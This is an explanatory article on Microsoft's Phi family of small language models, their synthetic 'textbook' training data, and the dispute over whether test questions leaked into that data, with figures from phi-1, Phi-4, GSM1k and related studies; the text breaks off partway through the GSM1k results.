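# Microsoft's Phi language models, their synthetic textbook data and the dispute over their benchmark scores

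## What are the Phi models, and what does Microsoft claim for them?

Phi is a family of small language models from Microsoft, which released the first, phi-1, in June 2023 and the latest, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, in March 2026. When phi-1 came out, most developers trained on as much web text as they could collect. The Phi team instead chose web text for its teaching value and added textbooks and exercises written by larger models. Microsoft reports that the Phi models match systems many times their size on standard tests. Critics say the training data included the test questions, or something very close to them.

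### Sizes, tokens and test scores

A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of one, from the tokens before it. It computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. phi-1 has 1.3 billion (1.3B) parameters. Every extra parameter uses memory and adds computation to each word of output, so a small model that could do a large one's work would be much cheaper to run and might fit on a phone.

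Researchers also measure training data in tokens. The number of unique tokens in the dataset is easy to confuse with the total number the model reads, which is larger when training makes several passes (epochs) over the same text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems. For each problem, the model gets the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and it writes the rest. A computer then runs the code against tests. The score, pass@1, is the share of problems the model solves with one attempt at each. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

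All three benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data, verbatim or reworded, and the model can then score well by recall. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone cheating. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) point out that variants of some test sets are available on public platforms, and that benchmarks such as MMLU often take their questions from the web.

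### The textbook thesis

When phi-1 appeared, the main guide to building better models was a set of findings called scaling laws. These describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developer spends more computation on it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a much larger model from another part of the company, uses a typical form:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the prediction error (the "loss"), C is the amount of computation, and A, α and E are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller models. No amount of computation reduces L below E. The fitted constants hold for one kind of training data, and researchers usually made progress by increasing C.

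Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, proposed changing the data instead. They had looked through random samples of public code and found many files that made no sense without other files or did little more than set constants. They argued that a model, like a human student, would learn slowly from such material, and conjectured that it would do better on text that was "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced", like a good textbook. Better data, in their view, could "dramatically change the shape of the scaling laws". In the formula, A would shrink or α would grow, so reaching the same error would take far less computation.

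They did not fit such a curve themselves, though. Their evidence consists mainly of benchmark scores for a handful of models at two sizes, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. These scores are enough to show that a small model can do unexpectedly well on a test, but they fall well short of establishing a new scaling law.

The idea came from TinyStories, a dataset published the month before by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, who also co-wrote the phi-1 paper. Eldan and Li had a large model write many short children's stories. To vary the stories, they put a few random words from a fixed vocabulary into each prompt and required the story to combine them. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) recalls that a model of only 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write coherent English. This worked partly because a model that only has to tell simple stories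 can use all its parameters for grammar and plot. phi-1 applied the same approach to simple Python functions, and phi-1.5 to common sense, where it is much less clear what a complete textbook would contain.

### The family from 2023 to 2026

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Microsoft's main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3B | 7B unique, about 50B read | 50.6% on HumanEval, against 33.6% for a 15.5B model |
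| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3B | 30B unique, 150B read | common-sense scores level with 7B to 13B models |
| Phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7B | 1.4T read | level with or better than certain Llama 2 models, up to 13B |
| Phi-3 | from April 2024 | 3.8B (mini), 7B, 14B | 3.3T (mini), 4.8T (others) | mini rivals GPT-3.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | August 2024 | 3.8B (mini) | 3.4T (mini) | better in languages other than English |
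| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14B | about 10T | beats GPT-4o on GPQA and MATH |
| Phi-4-mini, Phi-4-multimodal | February 2025 | 3.8B, 5.6B | 5T of text | match models twice their size on some tasks |
| Phi-4-reasoning, -reasoning-plus | April 2025 | 14B | Phi-4's, plus 16B | beat a 70B model, approach DeepSeek-R1 (671B) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | March 2026 | 15B | Phi-4-reasoning's, plus 200B of text and images | competitive with similar-sized models on far less multimodal data |

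(T stands for trillion. There are also smaller variants, such as Phi-4-mini-reasoning and the faster Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning that Windows Central described in *Microsoft's new 'flash' reasoning AI model ships with a hybrid architecture*.)

The token column shows that the later Phi models are small in parameters but not in training data. phi-1 had few parameters and little data, and it took four days to train on eight graphics processors. It was trained on roughly 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 700 for Phi-4. Phi-4 took around 2,000 times as much computation to train as phi-1, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The original promise that good data lets a developer get away with very little of it therefore doesn't describe the later models. For those, Microsoft mostly claims that they perform well for their parameter count, which is the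 size that matters when people run them.

The team behind Phi has also changed. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the early work at Microsoft Research, left for OpenAI in October 2024, though the Phi-4 report from that December still lists him as an author. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), which covers the March 2026 model, has six authors from the AI Frontiers group at Microsoft Research. Of these six, only Jyoti Aneja also co-wrote the phi-1 paper.

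Microsoft is phasing out the Phi name in its own products. In November 2026 it set out a plan to replace Phi Silica, the 3.8B model built into Windows, with Aion Instruct, a new 2.3B model. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) gives late January 2027 as the target for ordinary Windows users. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new model has already replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser. A different team, the Windows Applied Sciences Group, built Aion Instruct. *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (Local Model Watch, 2026) notes that its model card disclaims any strength in world knowledge.

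Microsoft AI went further and rejected the Phi approach for its own model, MAI-Thinking-1. It used no model-written text in pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. Microsoft AI argues that a model gains abilities quickly by imitating another model, but that this leaves it less robust and harder to steer in later training. MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, so the decision is weak evidence about what works best for models with 3 billion or 14 billion parameters. It does show that not everyone at Microsoft accepts the textbook thesis.

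### The headline comparisons

phi-1's claim rests on HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues report 50.6% for their model and 33.6% for StarCoder, an open coding model with 15.5B parameters and a trillion tokens of training. By the same rule of thumb, StarCoder took about 240 times as much computation. phi-1 also edged past GPT-3.5, its own teacher (the model that wrote its textbooks), which had 47%. These are striking numbers for a model of this size, but they come with some qualifications. The same table gives StarCoder 40.8% when it gets a suitable prompt. On MBPP, a second set of basic Python problems, the gap nearly closes, at 55.5% to 52.7%. And the computation count leaves out GPT-3.5, without which there would have been no textbooks.

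With phi-1.5 the team moved from code to ordinary language. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, phi-1.5 scored 73.4%, against 69.1% for Meta's 7B Llama 2 and 70.8% for the 13B Vicuna. The largest gap was in arithmetic, where phi-1.5 scored 40.2% on GSM8K and Llama 2 scored 14.6%. Li and colleagues mark phi-1.5's score as "via coding", meaning that the model solved the problems by writing programs, but they don't mark Llama 2's, so the two scores may not come from quite the same test. Llama 2 did better on MMLU, a test of knowledge, with 45.3% to phi-1.5's 37.6%. A 1.3B model can store only a limited number of facts, and later Phi models also score well on reasoning and poorly on knowledge.

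Phi-2 was twice the size of its predecessor, and Microsoft again compared it with Llama 2, this time up to the 13B version, as The Verge reported in *Microsoft says its newest compact “small language model,” Phi-2, is bigger* (2023). Microsoft's comparison of Phi-3-mini with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, drew wider attention. Microsoft said the 3.8B model rivalled GPT-3.5 while being small enough for a phone, and reported a score of 69% on MMLU.

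Microsoft compared Phi-4 with GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's main general model and also Phi-4's teacher. Phi-4 scored 56.1% to GPT-4o's 50.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 80.4% to 74.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Abdin and colleagues emphasize these results. They concede that earlier Phi models largely distilled their teacher, meaning that they learned to reproduce a larger model's abilities from its output. But they argue that a model that outperforms its teacher must have gained something from elsewhere, and they credit their methods for making data and for the later stages of training. The inference is reasonable if the scores weren't inflated by test questions in the training data. However, it applies only to a narrow area, because GPT-4o leads on the other eleven benchmarks in the same table, which range from coding to factual recall.

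The reasoning models, released in April 2025, work through a problem at length before they answer. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by training Phi-4 further on over 1.4 million prompts, with worked answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. It then gave the "plus" version a short round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on about 6,000 mathematics problems. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* that on most benchmarks both models beat a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also report results comparable to the full 671B DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

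That last comparison is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters (about 37B here) for any one token, so the two models differ much less in computation per token than in total size (14B against 671B). The AIME also has only 30 questions a year. According to the report, two five-run averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 percentage points, so Microsoft ran the 2025 test at least 50 times.

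Microsoft again claims to do more with less data in Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which takes images as well as text. Its post *Phi-4-reasoning-vision and the lessons of training a multimodal reasoning model* compares the model's 200 billion multimodal training tokens with more than a trillion for rivals such as Qwen 3 VL. The post also describes the underlying Phi-4 as a model of "400 billion unique tokens". The Phi-4 report, however, gives 400 billion as the size of the synthetic data alone and puts all training at about 10 trillion tokens, so adding up the post's figures gives far too low a total.

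### What Microsoft has released

The models' weights (the trained values of their parameters) are public. Microsoft offers the models through Azure, Hugging Face and Ollama under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, according to its *Phi open model family*. Phi-4 was at first available only on Azure and for non-commercial use, as *Phi-4 Beats Models Five Times Its Size* noted, and the MIT-licensed weights followed in January 2025. Microsoft calls the models open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate, since people outside the company can download, run and modify a Phi model but cannot rebuild one.

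Microsoft has not released the training data. The phi-1 paper outlines its datasets and prints a few samples, but Gunasekar and colleagues say that they left out some details of how they generated the synthetic text "for proprietary reasons". Later reports describe the method in more detail but still don't provide the datasets. This is the most important gap for the dispute over the scores, because outsiders can question a Phi model but can't search its training data for the questions on HumanEval or GSM8K. Microsoft has run such searches and reported the results, while its critics have had to rely on the models' behaviour.

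## How is textbook-quality data made, and how much does it explain?

Microsoft trained phi-1 on filtered web code and on textbooks and short exercises written by GPT-3.5. The exercises made up less than 3% of the tokens, yet they added more than 20 percentage points to the model's HumanEval score. Microsoft used far more elaborate methods to make the data for later Phi models, and outside researchers have since tested several of the ideas separately.

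### phi-1: a filter, textbooks and exercises

The filter started from about 35 billion tokens of Python, taken from The Stack (a collection of openly licensed code) and the question site StackOverflow. Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 of the 35 million files for how much they would teach a beginner. They then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, to predict GPT-4's grade for the rest. The forest's input is an embedding, a list of numbers that an existing code model computes to summarize each file. About 6 billion tokens passed the filter. In the team's published example, a file of short functions for measuring distances between vectors passes, while a class that mostly sets starting values for a text-editor plug-in fails.

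To measure the filter's effect, Microsoft's researchers trained models with 350 million parameters. The HumanEval score levelled off at 12.19% on unfiltered code, even after about 200 billion tokens. It reached 17.68% on filtered code in well under half as many training steps, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised it to 20.12%.

Those textbooks contain under a billion tokens of explanation mixed with code. Making them varied was hard because a language model given the same request repeatedly tends to return the same concepts and solutions with small changes. The team therefore varied the topic and intended audience in its prompts. It also generated about 880,000 exercises, totaling 180 million tokens, and varied those by constraining the function name instead. Each exercise has the same form as a HumanEval problem, with a solution added.

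After about eight passes over the filtered code and the textbooks, the 1.3B model scored 29%. Another seven hours of training on the exercises raised that to 50.6%. The exercises also raised the 350M model from 20% to 45%, so it beat a model almost four times its size that hadn't trained on them. This fits the textbook thesis, since changing the data did more than adding parameters, but the largest single improvement came from the exercises, which were the data most similar to the test.

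Gunasekar and colleagues think the exercises taught phi-1 more than a format. After training on them, the model also got better at using libraries such as Pygame and Tkinter, which the exercises don't cover. The team suggests that the exercises helped the model organize what it had already learned, but the evidence is a handful of examples that the team chose. The team also retrained phi-1 without the exercises most similar to HumanEval problems, and the model still beat StarCoder.

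### phi-1.5: synthetic text against web text

For phi-1.5, Li and colleagues chose 20,000 topics in science, daily life and similar areas, put samples of web text into the prompts for variety, and generated roughly 20 billion tokens. They added phi-1's data, which included 6 billion tokens of filtered code, the only human-written text in the mix. To find out what ordinary web text contributes, they also trained two models of the same size, one on filtered web text and code alone and one on web text, code and synthetic text together.

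| Score (%) | Filtered web only (95B unique tokens) | Synthetic (30B) | Both (100B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |
| WinoGrande | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| HellaSwag | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |

The synthetic data made an enormous difference in arithmetic and a large one in coding. It made no difference on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Li and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag depends more on memorized knowledge.

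The comparison doesn't control for several differences. The three datasets differ in size, and the model that combined both kinds of text was trained on 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5, so its lead over phi-1.5 could come from the longer training. A bigger problem is that the two models with synthetic data were also trained on phi-1's coding textbooks and exercises, while the web-only model's coding data was limited to filtered code. Because the two high GSM8K scores come from writing programs, some of that jump may be due to the coding exercises rather than the new textbooks. The synthetic text also differs from the web text in topic, style and number of worked questions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

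The evidence on filtering is cleaner, and it suggests a benefit of only a few points. Falcon-rw-1.3B, a model of the same size, was trained on the web dataset from which Li and colleagues took most of their web text. They kept 15% of that dataset. On MMLU their web-only model scored 30.9% to Falcon's 25.9%, and on HellaSwag 47.8% to 46.6%, but it was marginally behind on WinoGrande.

### How Microsoft made Phi-4's data

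The phi-1 team asked a model to write textbooks largely from what it had learned in training. For Phi-4, Microsoft relied much more on reworking text that people had written. Abdin and colleagues describe 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, each with its own prompts and seeds. A seed is a passage, a piece of code or a question that the generation starts from.

The team first looked for web pages, books and code repositories with educational value, cut them into passages, and scored each passage for its facts and reasoning. It took great care with these seed passages because small errors in one could badly damage the text that a model derived from it. The team also collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. It dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers varied widely. For the remaining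 questions, it used the most common answer in place of an official one.

A model then rewrote the passages as exercises, discussions or step-by-step reasoning, critiqued its own drafts against a list of criteria, and revised them. For code, the team often used a method it calls instruction reversal. It took existing code, had a model write an instruction that would produce it, and put the instruction before the code. It kept a pair only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original. The team also ran synthetic code against tests.

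Abdin and colleagues argue that text generated by a language model is easier for a model to learn from. A person writing up a mathematics solution may start with the final answer, having worked it out elsewhere. A model trained to predict the next token then has to predict the answer before it has any of the reasoning. Generated text can't have this problem to the same degree, because a model produced each token from the ones before. They also argue that it helps to rewrite facts in the style of a chat answer, because a model trained on a fact that appears only in forum posts may associate it with forum posts and fail to bring it up in a chat.

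The final mixture for Phi-4's pre-training was as follows.

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290B | 13.8 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290B | 5.2 |
| Filtered web | 15% | 1.3T | 1.2 |
| Code (original and synthetic) | 20% | 820B | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources, such as papers and books | 10% | 580B | 1.7 |

The epochs follow from the other columns. Phi-4 read about 10 trillion tokens, and 40% of that is 4 trillion. Only 290 billion unique synthetic tokens were available, and 4,000 / 290 ≈ 13.8, so the model went through the synthetic data almost 14 times. It read the filtered web text barely more than once. (The synthetic text and the rewrites add up to 580 billion unique tokens, more than the 400 billion that the same report gives for its synthetic datasets, so the two counts probably don't cover the same things.)

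Fourteen passes over the same data could lead a model to memorize it, a risk the team had checked in smaller runs. It kept the total number of tokens fixed and compared 4 passes over the synthetic data with 12. The runs with 12 passes scored higher on MMLU, even though they left less room for fresh web text.

### What synthetic text doesn't supply

Encouraged by this, the team trained a 13B model on synthetic data alone and compared it with phi-3-medium, the 14B model from the previous generation. The new model scored 4.9 points higher on MATH and 12.1 higher on HumanEval, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. When rewritten web pages made up half of the data, the gain on MATH grew to 8.1 points and the loss on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7. The synthetic data included newer sources than phi-3-medium had seen, so the gains may partly reflect better synthetic data rather than the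 absence of web text. The loss on TriviaQA is harder to explain this way, and Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more.

In trial runs with 7B models, a mixture with more synthetic text did slightly better on average but lost 3 points on TriviaQA. So the team accepted a slightly lower average and kept more web text in the final mixture.

A second finding also complicates a simple reading of the thesis. The team had collected tens of millions of human-written problems, and reports that these were "substantially more effective than synthetic questions". Rewriting the problems to get more of them also helped, but less. Many of the originals lacked a correct solution, so the team had a model generate answers and took a majority vote to get reliable ones.

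### Is it distillation?

Critics can object that this is an elaborate form of distillation. OpenAI paid to train a large model, Microsoft trained a small one on its output, and the small one unsurprisingly does well. Microsoft used GPT-4 to select phi-1's code and GPT-3.5 to write its textbooks. Even in the last stage of Phi-4's training, it used GPT-4o to judge most of the roughly 850,000 pairs of good and bad answers that taught Phi-4 which answers to prefer.

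Microsoft's reply rests on GPQA and MATH, the two tests on which Phi-4 outscores GPT-4o. But distilled models can beat their teachers. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained students to match a teacher's predictions as well as the original text, and found that even small, undertrained teachers improved larger students. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested a 300M teacher and a student of the same size. When the student trained on equal parts of the teacher's text and the original human text, it reached a loss of 3.44, better than the teacher's 3.71. When it trained on the teacher's text alone, its loss was 4.07, worse than the teacher's. Phi-4's training also mixed model-written and human text, although at a vastly larger scale.

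Phi-4's pipeline also gives the model a way to surpass its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. The most common answer out of many attempts will then nearly always be right. A student trained on these majority answers learns from data more accurate than the teacher's usual output. Running code against tests similarly improves the data by filtering out the teacher's mistakes.

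Phi-4 was not limited to GPT-4o's scores, which supports Microsoft's case, but most of its ability could still have come from GPT-4o. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives better evidence that synthetic data does more than pass on the generator's abilities. It reports that text from a fixed generator helped stronger student models more than weaker ones. If the students were only catching up with the generator, the stronger ones should have gained less.

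### Training the reasoning models

There is little to argue about with Phi-4-reasoning, because o3-mini wrote all the worked answers in its training data. Abdin and colleagues report that they put most of their effort into choosing the prompts, looking for problems just beyond what Phi-4 could do. Where a problem had no official answer, they took the most common answer from a strong model as correct, checked how often a weaker model such as Phi-4 agreed with it, and kept the problems where the weaker model fell clearly short. They also rewrote some problems so that a computer could check the result, for example by turning a proof that a triangle is isosceles into a question about the length of a side.

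The 1.4 million prompts and their answers contained 8.3 billion unique tokens, and Phi-4 trained on them for 16 billion tokens, or about two passes. The team got better results when it set the teacher model, o3-mini, to reason for longer, though Phi-4's answers also got longer.

For the "plus" version, the team added reinforcement learning on mathematics. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems, and a program scored them. Training then made answers more likely if they scored above the average for their problem. A correct answer scored 1 point, falling to as little as 0.5 if it ran past 25,600 tokens. A wrong answer scored between -1 and -0.5, with the lowest scores for short answers, which pushed the model to reason at greater length on problems it was getting wrong. Repetition also lowered the score.

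The team stopped training after 90 steps and about 6,000 problems. The AIME score had risen by more than 10%, and further training brought no more gains. The team chose the stopping point by the score on the 2024 AIME, so that year's result slightly overstates the model's ability. No teacher wrote these answers, so imitation explains this gain less than it explains the rest of the reasoning models' performance. The "plus" model's advantage over Phi-4-reasoning is mostly in mathematics, and it uses about 1.5 times as many tokens.

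### Outside tests of synthetic pre-training data

Microsoft hasn't released its data, so outside tests need a substitute. The closest is Cosmopedia, an open collection of over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that the open model Mixtral wrote in imitation of the Phi approach. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) compares it with BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's own method, which rewrites good web pages in many formats. Each synthetic dataset supplied 40% of its model's training tokens, and ordinary web text supplied the rest. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, an 8B model scored 56.6% with web text alone, 58.6% with Cosmopedia and 63.7% with BeyondWeb. A 3B model trained with BeyondWeb scored 60.8%, higher than the 8B model trained on web text alone.

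That last result is about the best outside support for the idea that better data can substitute for model size. But the factor is under three, not the ten of phi-1.5's boldest comparisons. DatologyAI also sells data curation. It started from web pages it had already selected for quality, so some of the gain comes from selection rather than rewriting.

The same team tested whether the benefit of textbooks comes from a large model's knowledge. It trained 1B models on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus another 10 billion tokens that varied between models. The model scored 45.5% when the second half repeated the web text, 46.7% when it was plain summaries of that text, written by an 8B model with a one-line prompt, and 47.1% when it was Cosmopedia. BeyondWeb reached 50.4%. Most of the gain from Cosmopedia therefore seems to come from packing information more densely, which an 8B model can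 do.

If summaries do nearly as well, a textbook may have no special value. Tao, Peng and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University tested this in *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026). They had models plan tables of contents from retrieved documents and write whole books, section by section. They then trained the same partly trained model (30B parameters, 3B active per token) on a further 200 billion tokens, 8% of them from books, and varied only that 8%. The model averaged 55.90 over 28 benchmarks with whole synthetic books, 54.88 with the same text split into separate sections, and 54.89 with sections from different books joined to the same length. Rewriting the source documents one at a time gave 54.73, about the same as the 54.81 from human-written books.

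So the order of a textbook seems to matter at least a little. However, Tao and colleagues ran each condition once, so the one-point gap could partly be luck. More than a fifth of that gap comes from GSM8K alone, where training on whole books scored 6.4 points higher than training on the split version. Whole books also gave the best result when they repeated the test on Llama 3 8B, which makes pure luck less likely.

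*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) contains the least favourable results for Phi's original recipe. The researchers trained over 1,000 models of up to 3B parameters. Models trained only on textbooks in the style of phi-1.5 had a clearly higher prediction error than models trained on unfiltered web text. A mix of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone. However, the researchers measured error on general English text, which a model trained on textbooks will predict badly even if it reasons well. They also left out code and mathematics, where Phi's gains are largest.

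In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at Hugging Face (2026) used benchmarks instead, and synthetic data looked better. They trained 1.2B models on 21 billion tokens, half web text and half web pages rewritten by a small model. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems gave an average score of 15.3 over 12 benchmarks, against 13.8 for DCLM, the best web dataset they tried. All the scores are low because the models are small and had little training. The best share of synthetic text was 60 to 80%, whereas Kang and colleagues, who used prediction error, had found about 30% best for rewritten text, so the best share evidently depends on what one measures. Phi-4's share, counting rewrites, is at least 55%.

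Both groups found that increasing the generator's size soon stopped helping. Kang and colleagues found that text from a 70B model was no better than text from an 8B one, and Niklaus and colleagues found that a 1B model did about as well as a 27B one. This weakens the distillation objection for rewritten text, because the source text already contains the facts. The finding applies less to Phi-4's difficult problems, which need a generator that can solve them. Niklaus and colleagues' results also support phi-1's concern with variety. One generator followed its instructions perfectly but began 76% of its outputs with the same word, and a model trained on its data did worse than one trained on sloppier, more varied data from another generator.

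The gains in their experiments were uneven, much like phi-1.5's. Reading comprehension and school science improved a lot, and rewriting pages as tables added almost 19 points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage. But on HellaSwag, the rewritten formats did worse than plain web text. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may come from the text resembling the benchmarks' format rather than being better for training in general.

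## Did test questions leak into the training data?

Microsoft has not released the training data, so the evidence comes from its own checks and from tests with new questions. phi-1's training exercises included close lookalikes of HumanEval problems. phi-1.5 and Phi-2 scored 5 or 6 points lower on new arithmetic problems than on GSM8K. But Phi-4 and its reasoning versions did well on mathematics contests held after Microsoft had collected their training data.

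### phi-1's lookalike exercises

Researchers usually check for contamination by searching for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both the test and the training data. Gunasekar and colleagues compared HumanEval's problem descriptions with phi-1's exercises. Only four problems shared a run of 13 words with an exercise, and all four matches were coincidences. In one, both texts defined the frequency of a number in the same words.

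This check misses problems that are the same in substance. For example, one HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list, while one of the exercises is to find the two closest holes on a line, and its solution has the same structure. To find such pairs, the team compared embeddings of the code and its syntax trees, which represent the structure of a program without its names and comments. It then removed the exercises that were too similar to a HumanEval problem and retrained phi-1. The mildest cut removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises, and the strictest removed 354,000, including many that only vaguely resemble a HumanEval problem.

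The table shows the scores after the strictest cut. It divides the HumanEval problems by whether the original exercises contained a lookalike.

| HumanEval problems solved (%) | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a lookalike | 59.5 | 52.6 | 45.7 |
| 48 without | 29.2 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
| All 164 | 50.6 | 45.1 | 41.5 |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain phi-1's performance, since the retrained model still beats StarCoder "by a large margin". But the margin is six problems out of 164, which could easily be chance.

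All three models did better on problems with a lookalike, including StarCoder, which never trained on Microsoft's exercises. Those problems are probably easier, so phi-1's higher score on them isn't by itself a sign of leakage. But phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder comes from them. On the 48 problems least like the exercises, the retrained phi-1 solved 13 and StarCoder solved 15. With the milder cuts, which leave more problems in this group, the retrained model was ahead by two or three. The fairest reading of these results is that the two models tied on this group.

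A tie with StarCoder is a good result for a model with a twelfth of its parameters, and it is easier to defend than Microsoft's claim. The retrained model solved over half of the problems whose lookalikes it had never seen, so phi-1 wasn't merely reciting. Its total score didn't change after the mildest cut and fell by nine problems after the strictest, though some of that drop may come from having 40% fewer exercises to learn from. A control run that dropped as many exercises at random would have separated the effect of less training data from the effect of removing lookalikes.

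Microsoft also had a separate team, with no access to the exercises or the final model, write 50 new problems in HumanEval's format. The team aimed for tasks unlikely to appear in real code or coding exercises. GPT-4 graded the solutions for quality, so the scores aren't the share of programs that passed tests. phi-1 got 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score "significantly higher", which a one-point lead on 50 problems can't support. They also write that the new problems rank the models as HumanEval does, but in their own table the 350M version of phi-1 leads StarCoder by 11 points on HumanEval and trails it by 6 on the new problems.

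phi-1's score on the new problems rose from 37% to 52% after it trained on the exercises. This supports Microsoft on one point, because it shows that the exercises taught the model something that carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

### Reworded questions

Outside researchers soon showed how much reworded test questions can raise a score. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, reworded the questions in MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval and trained models on the results. The models matched GPT-4 on all three benchmarks. A post about the same work, LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!*, reports that a 13B model reached 85.9% on MMLU this way, while a standard search for contamination found nothing. (LMSYS is the research group that started Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between two models' answers.)

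LMSYS proposed a stronger check. A program finds the training texts whose embeddings are closest to each test question, and GPT-4 then judges whether any of them is a reworded version. Using this method, the group found reworded test questions in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions written by a GPT model, and noted the similarity to phi-1's lookalikes. This could happen unintentionally. HumanEval had been public since 2021, so GPT-3.5 may well have been trained on it, and a model trained on a test can produce variations on its problems when asked for exercises.

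LMSYS also found reworded questions in StarCoder's training data, even though StarCoder's developers had removed files containing HumanEval's descriptions or solutions. StarCoder's score, which Microsoft used for comparison, may therefore also be too high.

### The accusation against phi-1.5, and a parody

GSM8K became part of the dispute in September 2023, when phi-1.5 came out. The AI researcher Susan Zhang posted examples in which phi-1.5 answered questions correctly in GSM8K's format but made mistakes after small changes. She suspected that the model had been trained on the benchmark. The Phi team denied this.

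Leaked questions could cause this kind of brittleness, but so could training a small model on very uniform text. phi-1 was just as brittle on tasks that belong to no benchmark. Gunasekar and colleagues report that it correctly wrote code for a neural network with three layers and an unusual extra function, but failed when they changed three layers to four. It tended to succeed again when they put a line importing the PyTorch library at the top of the prompt. A few chosen examples therefore can't settle whether phi-1.5 was trained on GSM8K questions.

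The same suspicion inspired a parody. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (Schaeffer, 2023) presents phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"), a model with a million parameters that scores 100% on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and other benchmarks. The paper attributes these scores to the "data quality" of a few small datasets, which are the benchmarks themselves. It closely imitates the Phi papers, including their title and their claims of broken scaling laws and surprising new abilities. One of phi-CTNL's abilities is reciting canaries, unique strings that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training data. A model that can recite a canary has almost certainly trained on the file containing it.

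Schaeffer is right that a small model's high scores don't prove its training data is good when outsiders can't inspect that data. But the parody doesn't test any Phi model. It describes a hypothetical model that learned only the test answers, which would fail completely on new questions.

### GSM1k: new problems of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The lead author is Hugh Zhang of Scale AI, a company that produces data for AI developers. Scale paid people about $180,000 in total to write and check GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. If the two sets are equally hard and a model does worse on GSM1k, its GSM8K score overstates its ability.

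The result depends on that second condition, so the team checked it in several ways. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier.

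Among the strongest models of the time, GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on the new problems in GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2 points higher on GSM1k. Most of the Phi models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) | Drop with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
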